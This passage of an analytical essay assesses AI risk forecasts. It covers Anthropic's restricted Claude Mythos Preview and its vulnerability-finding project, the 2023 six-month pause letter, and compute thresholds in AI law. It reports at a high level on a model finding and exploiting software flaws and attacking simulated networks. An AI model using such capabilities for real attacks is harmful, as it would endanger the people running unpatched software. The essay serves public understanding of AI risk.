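Anthropic had been using an early version internally since 24 February and had tested it on both real software and standard exercises. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without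 detecting it. Developers had fixed both flaws by the time of the announcement.

The tests also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos Preview succeeded 83% of the time and Opus 4.6 67%. The gap was much wider in a test of whether the models could exploit flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic cautioned in the model's system card, a report on capabilities and safety, that the Firefox test left out some of the browser's normal defences and that almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since repaired.

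Outside testers also had access before the announcement. In one exercise, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. No other leading model had done this. The testers concluded that the model could attack at least small, poorly defended networks from start to finish without help. Networks with active defenders would be harder to attack.

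Anthropic's scaling policy did not require it to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, and the company could end the restriction whenever it wished. Anthropic's review under that policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and the company found the risk of catastrophe low in each area. It assessed cyberattacks separately.

Anthropic's reason also included a forecast that no laboratory test could check. It expected that similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to less careful developers, and that the consequences for economies and public safety "could be severe". It hoped to give defenders a head start. Eleven organisations joined it as launch partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered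 them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

The EFF objected to the secrecy around GPT-2 on the grounds that no vendor could fix the danger. That objection is much weaker for Claude Mythos Preview, because the owner of a flawed program can fix it before attackers find the flaw. How much the head start helped depended mainly on how quickly owners made those fixes.

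### Nine weeks to a public release

Anthropic said in April that it wanted to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block dangerous requests. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less capable model. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. The post also said that Anthropic and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a general release.

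A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was one of two versions of a new model more capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic explained in the system card for the pair that Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The other version, Mythos 5, lacks those blocks, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called Fable 5 the best model available to the public. In October, Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

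In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, took this as proof that the alarm had been marketing. He summed up the pattern as "Scare, hype, release", and pointed out that some of the people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, now worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had warned Washington, its valuation had risen, and two months later anyone could pay to use such a model.

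Marcus is right that Anthropic gained from the attention, and the one-week gap is awkward for the company. Either it finished the safeguards very quickly, or its description of them on 2 June was already out of date, or it released Fable 5 with weaker protection than it had said was necessary. But the public did not receive what Anthropic had withheld in April, because Fable 5 was meant to refuse the work that had caused the concern, and only selected users kept access to the unblocked version. The release would support Marcus's reading better if Anthropic had lifted its restriction on cyberattacks entirely, as OpenAI lifted its restriction on GPT-2 by publishing the full model.

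The Decoder argued that the two cases differed in their evidence, and quoted outsiders who had noticed a change themselves. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written security reports had gone from laughable to useful within about a month. Simon Willison acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement, but he expected that the caution was justified this time. Kroah-Hartman was describing AI tools in general, so his account makes the danger more credible but also suggests that restricting one model could have only a limited effect.

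*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took a position between these two. It accepted that the caution might be warranted but also saw "elements of a publicity stunt". It argued that as long as Mythos Preview outperformed its competitors, Anthropic had little to lose by waiting and could build interest before a commercial launch. Anthropic could have this motive even if the danger is real, so evidence of one does not count against the other.

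### Flaws found, fixed and exploited in 2026

Later results confirmed that Mythos Preview could find many flaws. In an update on 22 May, Anthropic (2026) reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The British government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

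Repairs went much more slowly. By 22 May, developers of open-source software had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many of these developers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called it "weird" that so few of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without publishing the details.

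By November the security company VulnCheck was openly sceptical. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in open-source software, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 findings had arrived since September, but only 15 fixes. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave a higher number of repairs for the same date:

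| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to developers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

Comparing the 217 repaired flaws with the 37,966 candidates makes the project look worse than it was, because Anthropic had never sent most of the candidates to anyone. Developers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws it reported. The count also leaves out most of the partners' work on their own products. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that the count never includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software. Mozilla alone made 271 repairs, more than the 217 counted.

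Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms hold up better. In September its researcher Patrick Garrity (2026) had already noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger and the dashboard did not match on repairs. He also found that, among flaws both Claude and the software's developers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the developers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic's early announcements of "thousands" of serious flaws relied heavily on the model's own ratings, so they probably overstated how many were serious.

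Anthropic had identified human checking as the bottleneck by May. It was still the bottleneck in October, when Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates. The new service sends findings to projects that ask for them. VulnCheck objected that this moves the checking onto the developers, and noted that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

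The forecast of harm depends on how often attackers use the flaws. VulnCheck tracks this by comparing reports of real attacks with the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. In the first half of 2026 the list grew 45% faster than in the previous six months, while the number of flaws newly known to be exploited rose by 10%, to 495. Of 1,061 flaws researchers had found with AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) called the effect of AI "real but modest" and thought giving defenders access to strong models was more likely to help them than to help attackers. By November VulnCheck had traced 442 entries on the list to Anthropic, and attackers had used two of them.

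The same analysis also shows, less comfortingly, that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), the list itself was running more than 46% above forecasters' original estimate by the middle of the year, partly because of AI. But Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, found that in early 2026 attackers mostly used AI to improve familiar methods and rarely let it run attacks on its own.

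These results do not refute Anthropic's warning, which was about what would happen if such a model became available without safeguards. VulnCheck counted flaws that researchers had disclosed, usually so that someone could fix them. An attacker with an unrestricted model would look for flaws that nobody had reported. The number of attacks would stay low if the restriction worked or if the danger had been exaggerated. The prediction that many rivals would catch up is easier to check, but the period it covers runs until June 2027.

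### The direction of error and the evidence beforehand

| Case | Direction of the error | Measured beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Danger overstated: most misuse came later and did less damage than OpenAI expected | Quality of sample texts, but no tests of misuse by real or simulated attackers |
| OpenAI's openness, 2015 | Danger of sharing understated, if Sutskever's later view is right; cost of research clearly understated | Nothing, since the systems in question did not exist |
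| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | No clear error yet; severity of many flaws probably overstated, harm modest so far | Flaws in real software, comparisons with earlier models, simulated attacks by outside testers |

OpenAI's promise of openness shows that a mistaken forecast can also make a company too relaxed, although the evidence that the forecast was wrong comes mostly from the people who changed their minds. Understating a danger can be harder to correct than overstating it, because a developer cannot recall a published model.

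Anthropic had far better evidence in 2026 than OpenAI had in 2019, but most of it was about what its model could do. Its tests could not show how many attackers would want such a tool, how soon competitors would offer one, or how quickly volunteers would fix their software. If Anthropic expected the delay to be long enough for most fixes, it was too hopeful. The software industry usually gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw before it is made public, and Fable 5 came out after 63. After that, people running unfixed software depended largely on the safeguards in Fable 5 and on the care of everyone with access to Mythos 5.

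## The six-month pause letter and the guess about how much time was needed

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview partly to give software developers time to make repairs, but most repairs took longer than the restriction lasted. Three years earlier, the Future of Life Institute had made a bigger guess in its pause letter, which allowed at least six months for experts to write safety rules. No laboratory paused, so we don't know what a pause would have achieved. Later events show how soon larger models arrived, how long rules took to write, and how companies and governments responded.

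### What the institute asked for

The institute wanted laboratories to pause only the training of models "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. They could keep selling and improving their existing models. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors".

During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would jointly write safety protocols, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. The protocols were meant to ensure that systems that complied were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Future of Life Institute also wanted governments to speed up work on new regulators, the tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for AI-generated content and liability for harm.

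In *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Fortune, 2023), Kahn noted that the letter did not explain how to measure a model's power or how anyone would verify a pause. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed training compute as the measure, with the pause applying to runs above some threshold. But OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so both inspectors and laboratories that wanted to comply would have had to guess the threshold.

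The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The published list of prominent signatories includes Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and a few researchers at DeepMind. It does not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, whose conduct the institute most wanted to change.

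Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of AI models, estimates that Grok-3 was trained with about 22 times as many operations as GPT-4, making it the first model to exceed 10²⁶. Musk had asked others to stop at GPT-4's level for a time, but he had not promised to stay there himself.

### Assertions, questions and headlines

The case for the pause depended on four predictions: that much stronger models were close, that they would carry grave risks, that six months was long enough to produce useful protocols, and that the laboratories, or else governments, would be willing to act.

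The institute stated only parts of this argument. It said that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, that current systems were reaching that level at general tasks, and that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build stronger ones. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to get independent reviews before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power, and replied, "That point is now." It gave no date for the arrival of a dangerous system and no estimate of how likely one was.

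The letter's most alarming ideas appeared as questions about whether to let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", automate all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilisation. A question cannot be proved false, so this wording makes the institute's forecast hard to test. The word "superintelligence" appears only in a book title in a footnote, and the letter contains no prediction that AI will kill everyone.

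Some press reports were less careful. Fortune's headline called the proposed pause a "6-month ban on creating powerful A.I.", although Kahn's article said work on existing systems could continue. Kahn also wrote that the letter raised the prospect of a superintelligence that could endanger all human civilisation. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* described the letter as "hinting that AI might one day destroy humanity". These descriptions are fair guesses at what the institute's leaders believed, but they went further than what signatories had agreed to.

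The institute was also vague about whether six months would be enough. It asked for "at least" that long and didn't explain how it chose the figure. In its answers to common questions, it admitted that its wider programme "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped the pause would build the political will for the rest. This leaves only the modest forecast that six months would be enough for a useful start.

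### The training runs a pause would have stopped

When an interviewer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked Sam Altman about the letter in April 2023, he replied that an earlier draft had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, and called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*. In May he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had no plans to start in the next six months. On 28 May 2024, fourteen months after the letter, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". If these statements are accurate, a six-month pause would not have delayed the next flagship model of the company that most alarmed the institute behind the letter.

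Google had a large training run under way. At its developer conference on 10 May 2023 (Manyika and Dean, 2023, *Google Research at I/O 2023*), chief executive Sundar Pichai presented plans for a new model called Gemini, which Google (2023) described as "still in training". Epoch AI's published estimates show which models of the period probably used more compute than GPT-4.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 |
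|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 times |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 times |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 times |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 times |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 times |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 times |

Most of these figures are rough. Epoch had to infer some models' compute from their test scores, a method it found to be off by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4 Turbo could therefore fall on either side of the line, as could GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was probably above it, and its training run is the only publicly known one that a pause from March to September 2023 would fairly clearly have interrupted.

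Grok-3, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times GPT-4's level, came nearly two years after the letter. If "more powerful" means trained with more compute, as the institute suggested, its prediction that much stronger systems were imminent was early.

But compute measured only part of what the laboratories were doing. Altman said that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4, with "all sorts of safety issues" that the letter had left out. Gizmodo cited a plug-in, released in late March, that let the model browse the internet. Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, raised a similar worry in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, where he said that plug-ins for ChatGPT had led within weeks to Auto-GPT, a free program that gives a model access to source code and the internet. Neither product required a larger training run, so the pause would have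 allowed both.

### Six, twelve and thirty-six months later

The six months ended on 22 September 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had taken effect three days earlier, so one company had written a protocol within the time the institute proposed. But other laboratories had not agreed to it, and Anthropic could change it. The White House had also persuaded technology companies to make voluntary safety commitments, which Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, called "not nearly up to the task" in his interview with Axios.

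In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Marcus complained of "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". He pointed out that no new laws had passed and no large company had promised to be open about its training data.

Governments did more in the following six months. The Future of Life Institute's *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024) reported that President Biden issued his executive order, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament voted for the AI Act on 13 March 2024. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) welcomed these steps on the letter's first anniversary but wrote that the companies had "if anything" sped up. He still called for shared protocols and independent audits.

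| Time after the letter | In place | Still missing or since lost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, September 2023 | Anthropic's own policy; voluntary commitments to the White House | Shared protocols; any new law |
| 12 months, March 2024 | Biden's order; Bletchley Declaration; Parliament's vote for the AI Act | Shared protocols; final adoption of the AI Act |
| 36 months, March 2026 | AI Act; California's SB 53 | Shared protocols; Biden's order, which Trump had revoked; Anthropic's commitment to pause |

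After three years, laws imposed real duties, but there was no set of protocols that all the leading laboratories had written together and outsiders had audited. Nothing in place came close to proving safety beyond a reasonable doubt. If the institute expected such protocols within six months, it was far too optimistic.

This evidence is not quite a fair test, because the laboratories kept competing throughout. With their largest projects on hold, they would have had more staff free for safety work and less to lose by cooperating. But Anthropic's experience suggests that getting rivals to agree on a protocol takes much longer than drafting one. The institute's own precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, supports this. Biologists there drew up rules for combining DNA from different organisms after choosing to halt their own riskier experiments, whereas in 2023 the institute was asking companies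 to stop while they were competing for a new market.

### What the signatories expected

Many of the letter's signatories did not expect a pause. Two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, documented this in *Why They're Worried* (2023), which they wrote for a university course that spring. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly all the early signatories at MIT, and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 people, and the others filled in a form. The participants lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

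Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Several disliked much of the text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and fellow computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the institute had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Most did not share the fear of catastrophe they saw in parts of the letter.

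The letter's signatories wanted others to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious" and believed it had worked, though he admitted this was impossible to know. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was thinking of regulators, since he did not believe signatures alone would change anything. Others wanted to reach the public. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave reliably in new situations, said he would be happy with the side-effects even if the moratorium failed.

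Their worries varied as much as their aims and included disinformation, phishing, lost jobs, the treatment of poorly paid content moderators, and the power of a few companies. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was one of the few who worried most about human extinction. He argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged that their sample was very small and biased. About three-quarters of the people they wrote to did not take part, and early signatories whom the institute had approached personally may differ from the thousands who added their names later. One strength of the study is that most interviews took place in April and early May 2023, when the proposed six months had hardly begun, so the signatories were not revising their expectations after a failure.

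The same defence is weaker for Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, because he spoke after the six months were over. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause", he told Semafor, a news site. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, asked what he had wanted instead. Tegmark said that many people were anxious about AI but afraid of being called Luddites, and that his main goal had been to make them feel safe discussing a slowdown. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute, also said he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known.

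These supporters signed because they expected a dramatic request to start a debate, not because they expected laboratories or governments to stop. Their forecast was largely accurate. The Senate held hearings, and pollsters found widespread concern. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable systems, along with safety standards and independent audits, all of which resemble items on the institute's list. It is unclear how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already made AI a major public topic.

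A gap between the stated reason and the real one does harm even when the real aim is achieved. Readers who took the request literally thought it was a poor plan. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the laboratory Inflection AI, accused the organisers of "virtue signaling" and told Axios that they had lost credibility with the developers whose help they needed. By then Aguirre was talking about "slowing down" AI rather than a six-month pause.

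### Too short, too vague or aimed at the wrong danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought the institute was asking for too little. In his TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he granted that a six-month moratorium would be better than none. But he saw no plan for making advanced AI safe and no prospect of having one "in any reasonable time window". He also argued that humanity would get no second attempt after a fatal mistake. If he is right, a short pause would only delay the disaster by a few months.

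The letter contains an answer to him. Besides the six-month pause, the institute proposed that developers build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. That rule has no time limit, so anyone who took it seriously would have continued the pause until the protocols were ready. But the institute undermined this reading when it announced in September that the letter had "expired".

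The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that there was no stated plan for the six months. The institute had said that the pause should produce shared protocols, and three weeks after the letter it published a paper with policy recommendations. But the letter did not explain who would bring the laboratories together, what tests the protocols would contain or how anyone would know that they were good enough. Without a way to judge the protocols, neither side could have said in September whether it was safe to resume.

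The AI researcher Nora Belrose also objected that a pause creates a backlog of unused computing power. Companies keep buying chips while they wait, and when the pause ends they can train a much larger model at once, with less time to learn from intermediate ones. Epoch's figures show that Grok-3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 23 months later, so the largest runs grew roughly 2.2-fold every six months. At that rate, the first run after a six-month pause might have been a little over twice as large as the one the pause prevented, while a three-year pause would lead to a jump of more than a hundredfold. The objection is fairly weak against the institute's proposal and stronger against a long halt, although companies would probably buy fewer chips if they expected to wait for years.

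The institute assured readers that six months "is not long enough" for foreign competitors to catch up with American laboratories. The claim is plausible for such large projects, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope that rival companies would negotiate, test and adopt a common set of protocols in the same time.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs Landing AI, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He said it would hold up useful work in education and healthcare, and that only governments could enforce it. He also opposed government enforcement, because governments would be stopping a technology they did not understand. The delay to useful work would have been limited, since companies could have kept building products with GPT-4. He was right that nobody had a realistic way to enforce a pause, and the institute's staff were still working out what to measure.

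The sharpest criticism came from researchers who study the harm AI already does. The institute's first footnote, on the profound risks of AI, begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Bender objected to how the institute used it. According to Kahn, she wrote that the harms "have never been about 'too powerful A.I.'" and listed the concentration of power, oppression, and damage to the information supply and the environment. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University feared that the letter would add to the hype, distract from existing harm and benefit the companies it was meant to restrain. In a longer critique, he and his colleague Sayash Kapoor described the dangers in the letter as science fiction.

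The institute replied that the two sets of concerns are compatible, and pointed to its support for the AI Act and other measures against present harms. The interviews by Struckman and Kupiec partly support this reply, since many signatories shared Bender's worries. Her criticism still applies to the remedy, because a pause on training larger models would have done little about biased decisions, underpaid workers or false statements from models already in use.

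### The feared effects in 2026

Propaganda is the easiest to check of the four dangers that the institute raised as questions. The persuasion experiments described earlier suggest the fear was reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that machine-made propaganda has overwhelmed public debate.

The other questions concern more distant outcomes. People still do most of the world's work, machines have not replaced humanity, and humans have not lost control of civilisation. These facts would count against a forecast of disaster within three years, but the institute never gave such a date. They are little evidence either way about a danger that was supposed to grow as the models became more powerful.

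The letter also does not mention hacking, which was Anthropic's main reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Clark found a similar gap in OpenAI's list of misuses for GPT-2. A group can be right to worry about AI in general and still fail to predict which danger will arrive first. This favours protocols that test for many kinds of harm, and the institute had left open what its protocols would contain.

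### From six months to conditions

In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which dropped the fixed six-month period. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably. The institute counts 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the pause letter.

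| | Pause letter, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| Ends | After at least six months | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Main guess | How long protocols take | Whether people can recognise the approach of superintelligence in time |

The new wording addresses Yudkowsky's complaint about length and, by listing what must change before work resumes, part of Aaronson's about the missing plan. It also removes the need to guess how many months safety research will take. But the conditions are hard to measure, because the institute did not specify what share of scientists makes a consensus or how to establish public support. Opponents of AI could therefore keep arguing that the conditions have not been met, and companies could announce too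 early that they have. The ban also covers a kind of system that nobody has built, whereas a laboratory in 2023 could at least compare its next training run with an estimate for GPT-4.

The statement could attract broad support partly because it required less of companies in the short term. A laboratory could keep working on its current models and say that none of them was superintelligence. The earlier demand would have required Google to interrupt a particular training run within days.

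By 2026 the leaders of some AI laboratories publicly favoured slowing down. This fits the institute's guess in 2023 that they "would like a pause" but felt too much competitive pressure to stop. It does not show that they would have stopped in 2023 if others had, or that they would do so now. A company gives up little by calling for a general slowdown until someone has to go first, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause.

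In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute welcomed their calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building" but asked for practical solutions, which its own pause letter had also lacked.

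## Fixed compute thresholds and the stand-in measure that drifted

The Future of Life Institute proposed using training compute to determine which training runs its pause would cover. Seven months after the letter, President Biden used the same measure in his executive order, and lawmakers in Europe, California and New York also adopted it. A compute threshold depends on forecasts much as a pledge does, because it must remain a good way to identify dangerous models for as long as the rule lasts.

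The reasoning behind these laws has four steps:

1. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable.
2. More capable models are generally more dangerous.
3. Both relations stay stable while the rule is in force, so a given number of operations keeps marking about the same danger.
4. If they do not stay stable, someone with the authority to change the number will do so in time.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended the first two steps in detail. For the first, they relied on the known link between compute and prediction errors. For the second, they argued that a skill such as hacking helps attackers as well as defenders. People also use a capable model more widely and rely on it more, so its failures do more harm.

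Compute also has practical advantages. A company can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites Jack Clark's rough estimate that training a model costs $7–10 million at 10²⁵ operations and $70–100 million at 10²⁶.

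### Why lawmakers chose 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, protection of the weights and results of safety tests |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
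| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information and report serious incidents |

Biden's order was aimed at future models. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, it expressed concern about models that could help non-experts make weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. European lawmakers set their threshold lower. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write that lawmakers probably did this to cover models as capable as the best ones available when they were drafting the law. Lennart Heim co-wrote both this study and the 2024 paper of the same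 name.

California's legislature first used the 10²⁶ compute threshold in SB 1047, together with a training cost of $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties.

Heim and Koessler calculated that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, ten thousand of these chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ operations.

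### DeepSeek-V3, a strong model below both lines

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from two figures that developers sometimes publish, using the approximation

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (weights) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The six comes from the work done for each parameter and token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

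The Chinese company DeepSeek published its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and only these active parameters count in the compute estimate. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the European threshold, a thirtieth of the American one, and less than a sixth of the 2.1 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.

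V3 was nevertheless a better model than GPT-4. DeepSeek reported that V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek's other comparisons put V3 roughly level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models of 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests into a single capability scale, on which the best models gain about 0.55 points a year. GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.97. If DeepSeek's comparisons were fair, V3 was several months of progress ahead of GPT-4.

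The AI Act therefore presumes that GPT-4 has high-impact capabilities but does not presume this of a stronger model released 21 months later. Once the Commission learns of a model below the threshold, it can still place that model in the same category by a separate decision.

### How fast the required compute falls

DeepSeek could do more with less because developers had found better training methods and better data. If a certain capability takes C₀ operations to reach at the start, and the amount needed halves every h months, then after t months it takes

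C(t) = C₀ / 2^(t/h)

The most cited estimate of h comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the prediction errors of 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, along with each model's size and amount of training text. They started from a standard scaling law,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which L is the model's error, E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. They then let each parameter and each token count for more with every passing year, as if newer models were larger than they really were. The rate that best fitted the data implied that the compute needed for a given error had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14.

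With h = 8 months, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 takes 10²⁶ / 2^4.5, or about 4.4 × 10²⁴, after 36 months. The result is 7 × 10²³ if h is 5 months and 1.7 × 10²⁵ if it is 14. No model had reached 10²⁶ in 2023, so this example is hypothetical, but a similar calculation can be checked against a real model. Starting from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ and allowing 21 months, the formula gives 3.4 × 10²⁴, almost exactly what DeepSeek used for V3. Since V3 was also more capable than GPT-4, the compute needed to match GPT-4 probably fell somewhat faster than this.

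More recent estimates are mostly higher, and very uncertain. Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, reviewed them in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published higher estimates in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher looked for the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level of capability with the least compute. He estimated that the amount needed had fallen 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged the results.

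| Basis of the estimate | Fall per year | Halving time | What 10²⁶ becomes after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of 231 models, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 8 months | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Capability scale built from 38 tests | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Most economical models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months | 5 × 10²⁰ to 2 × 10²² |

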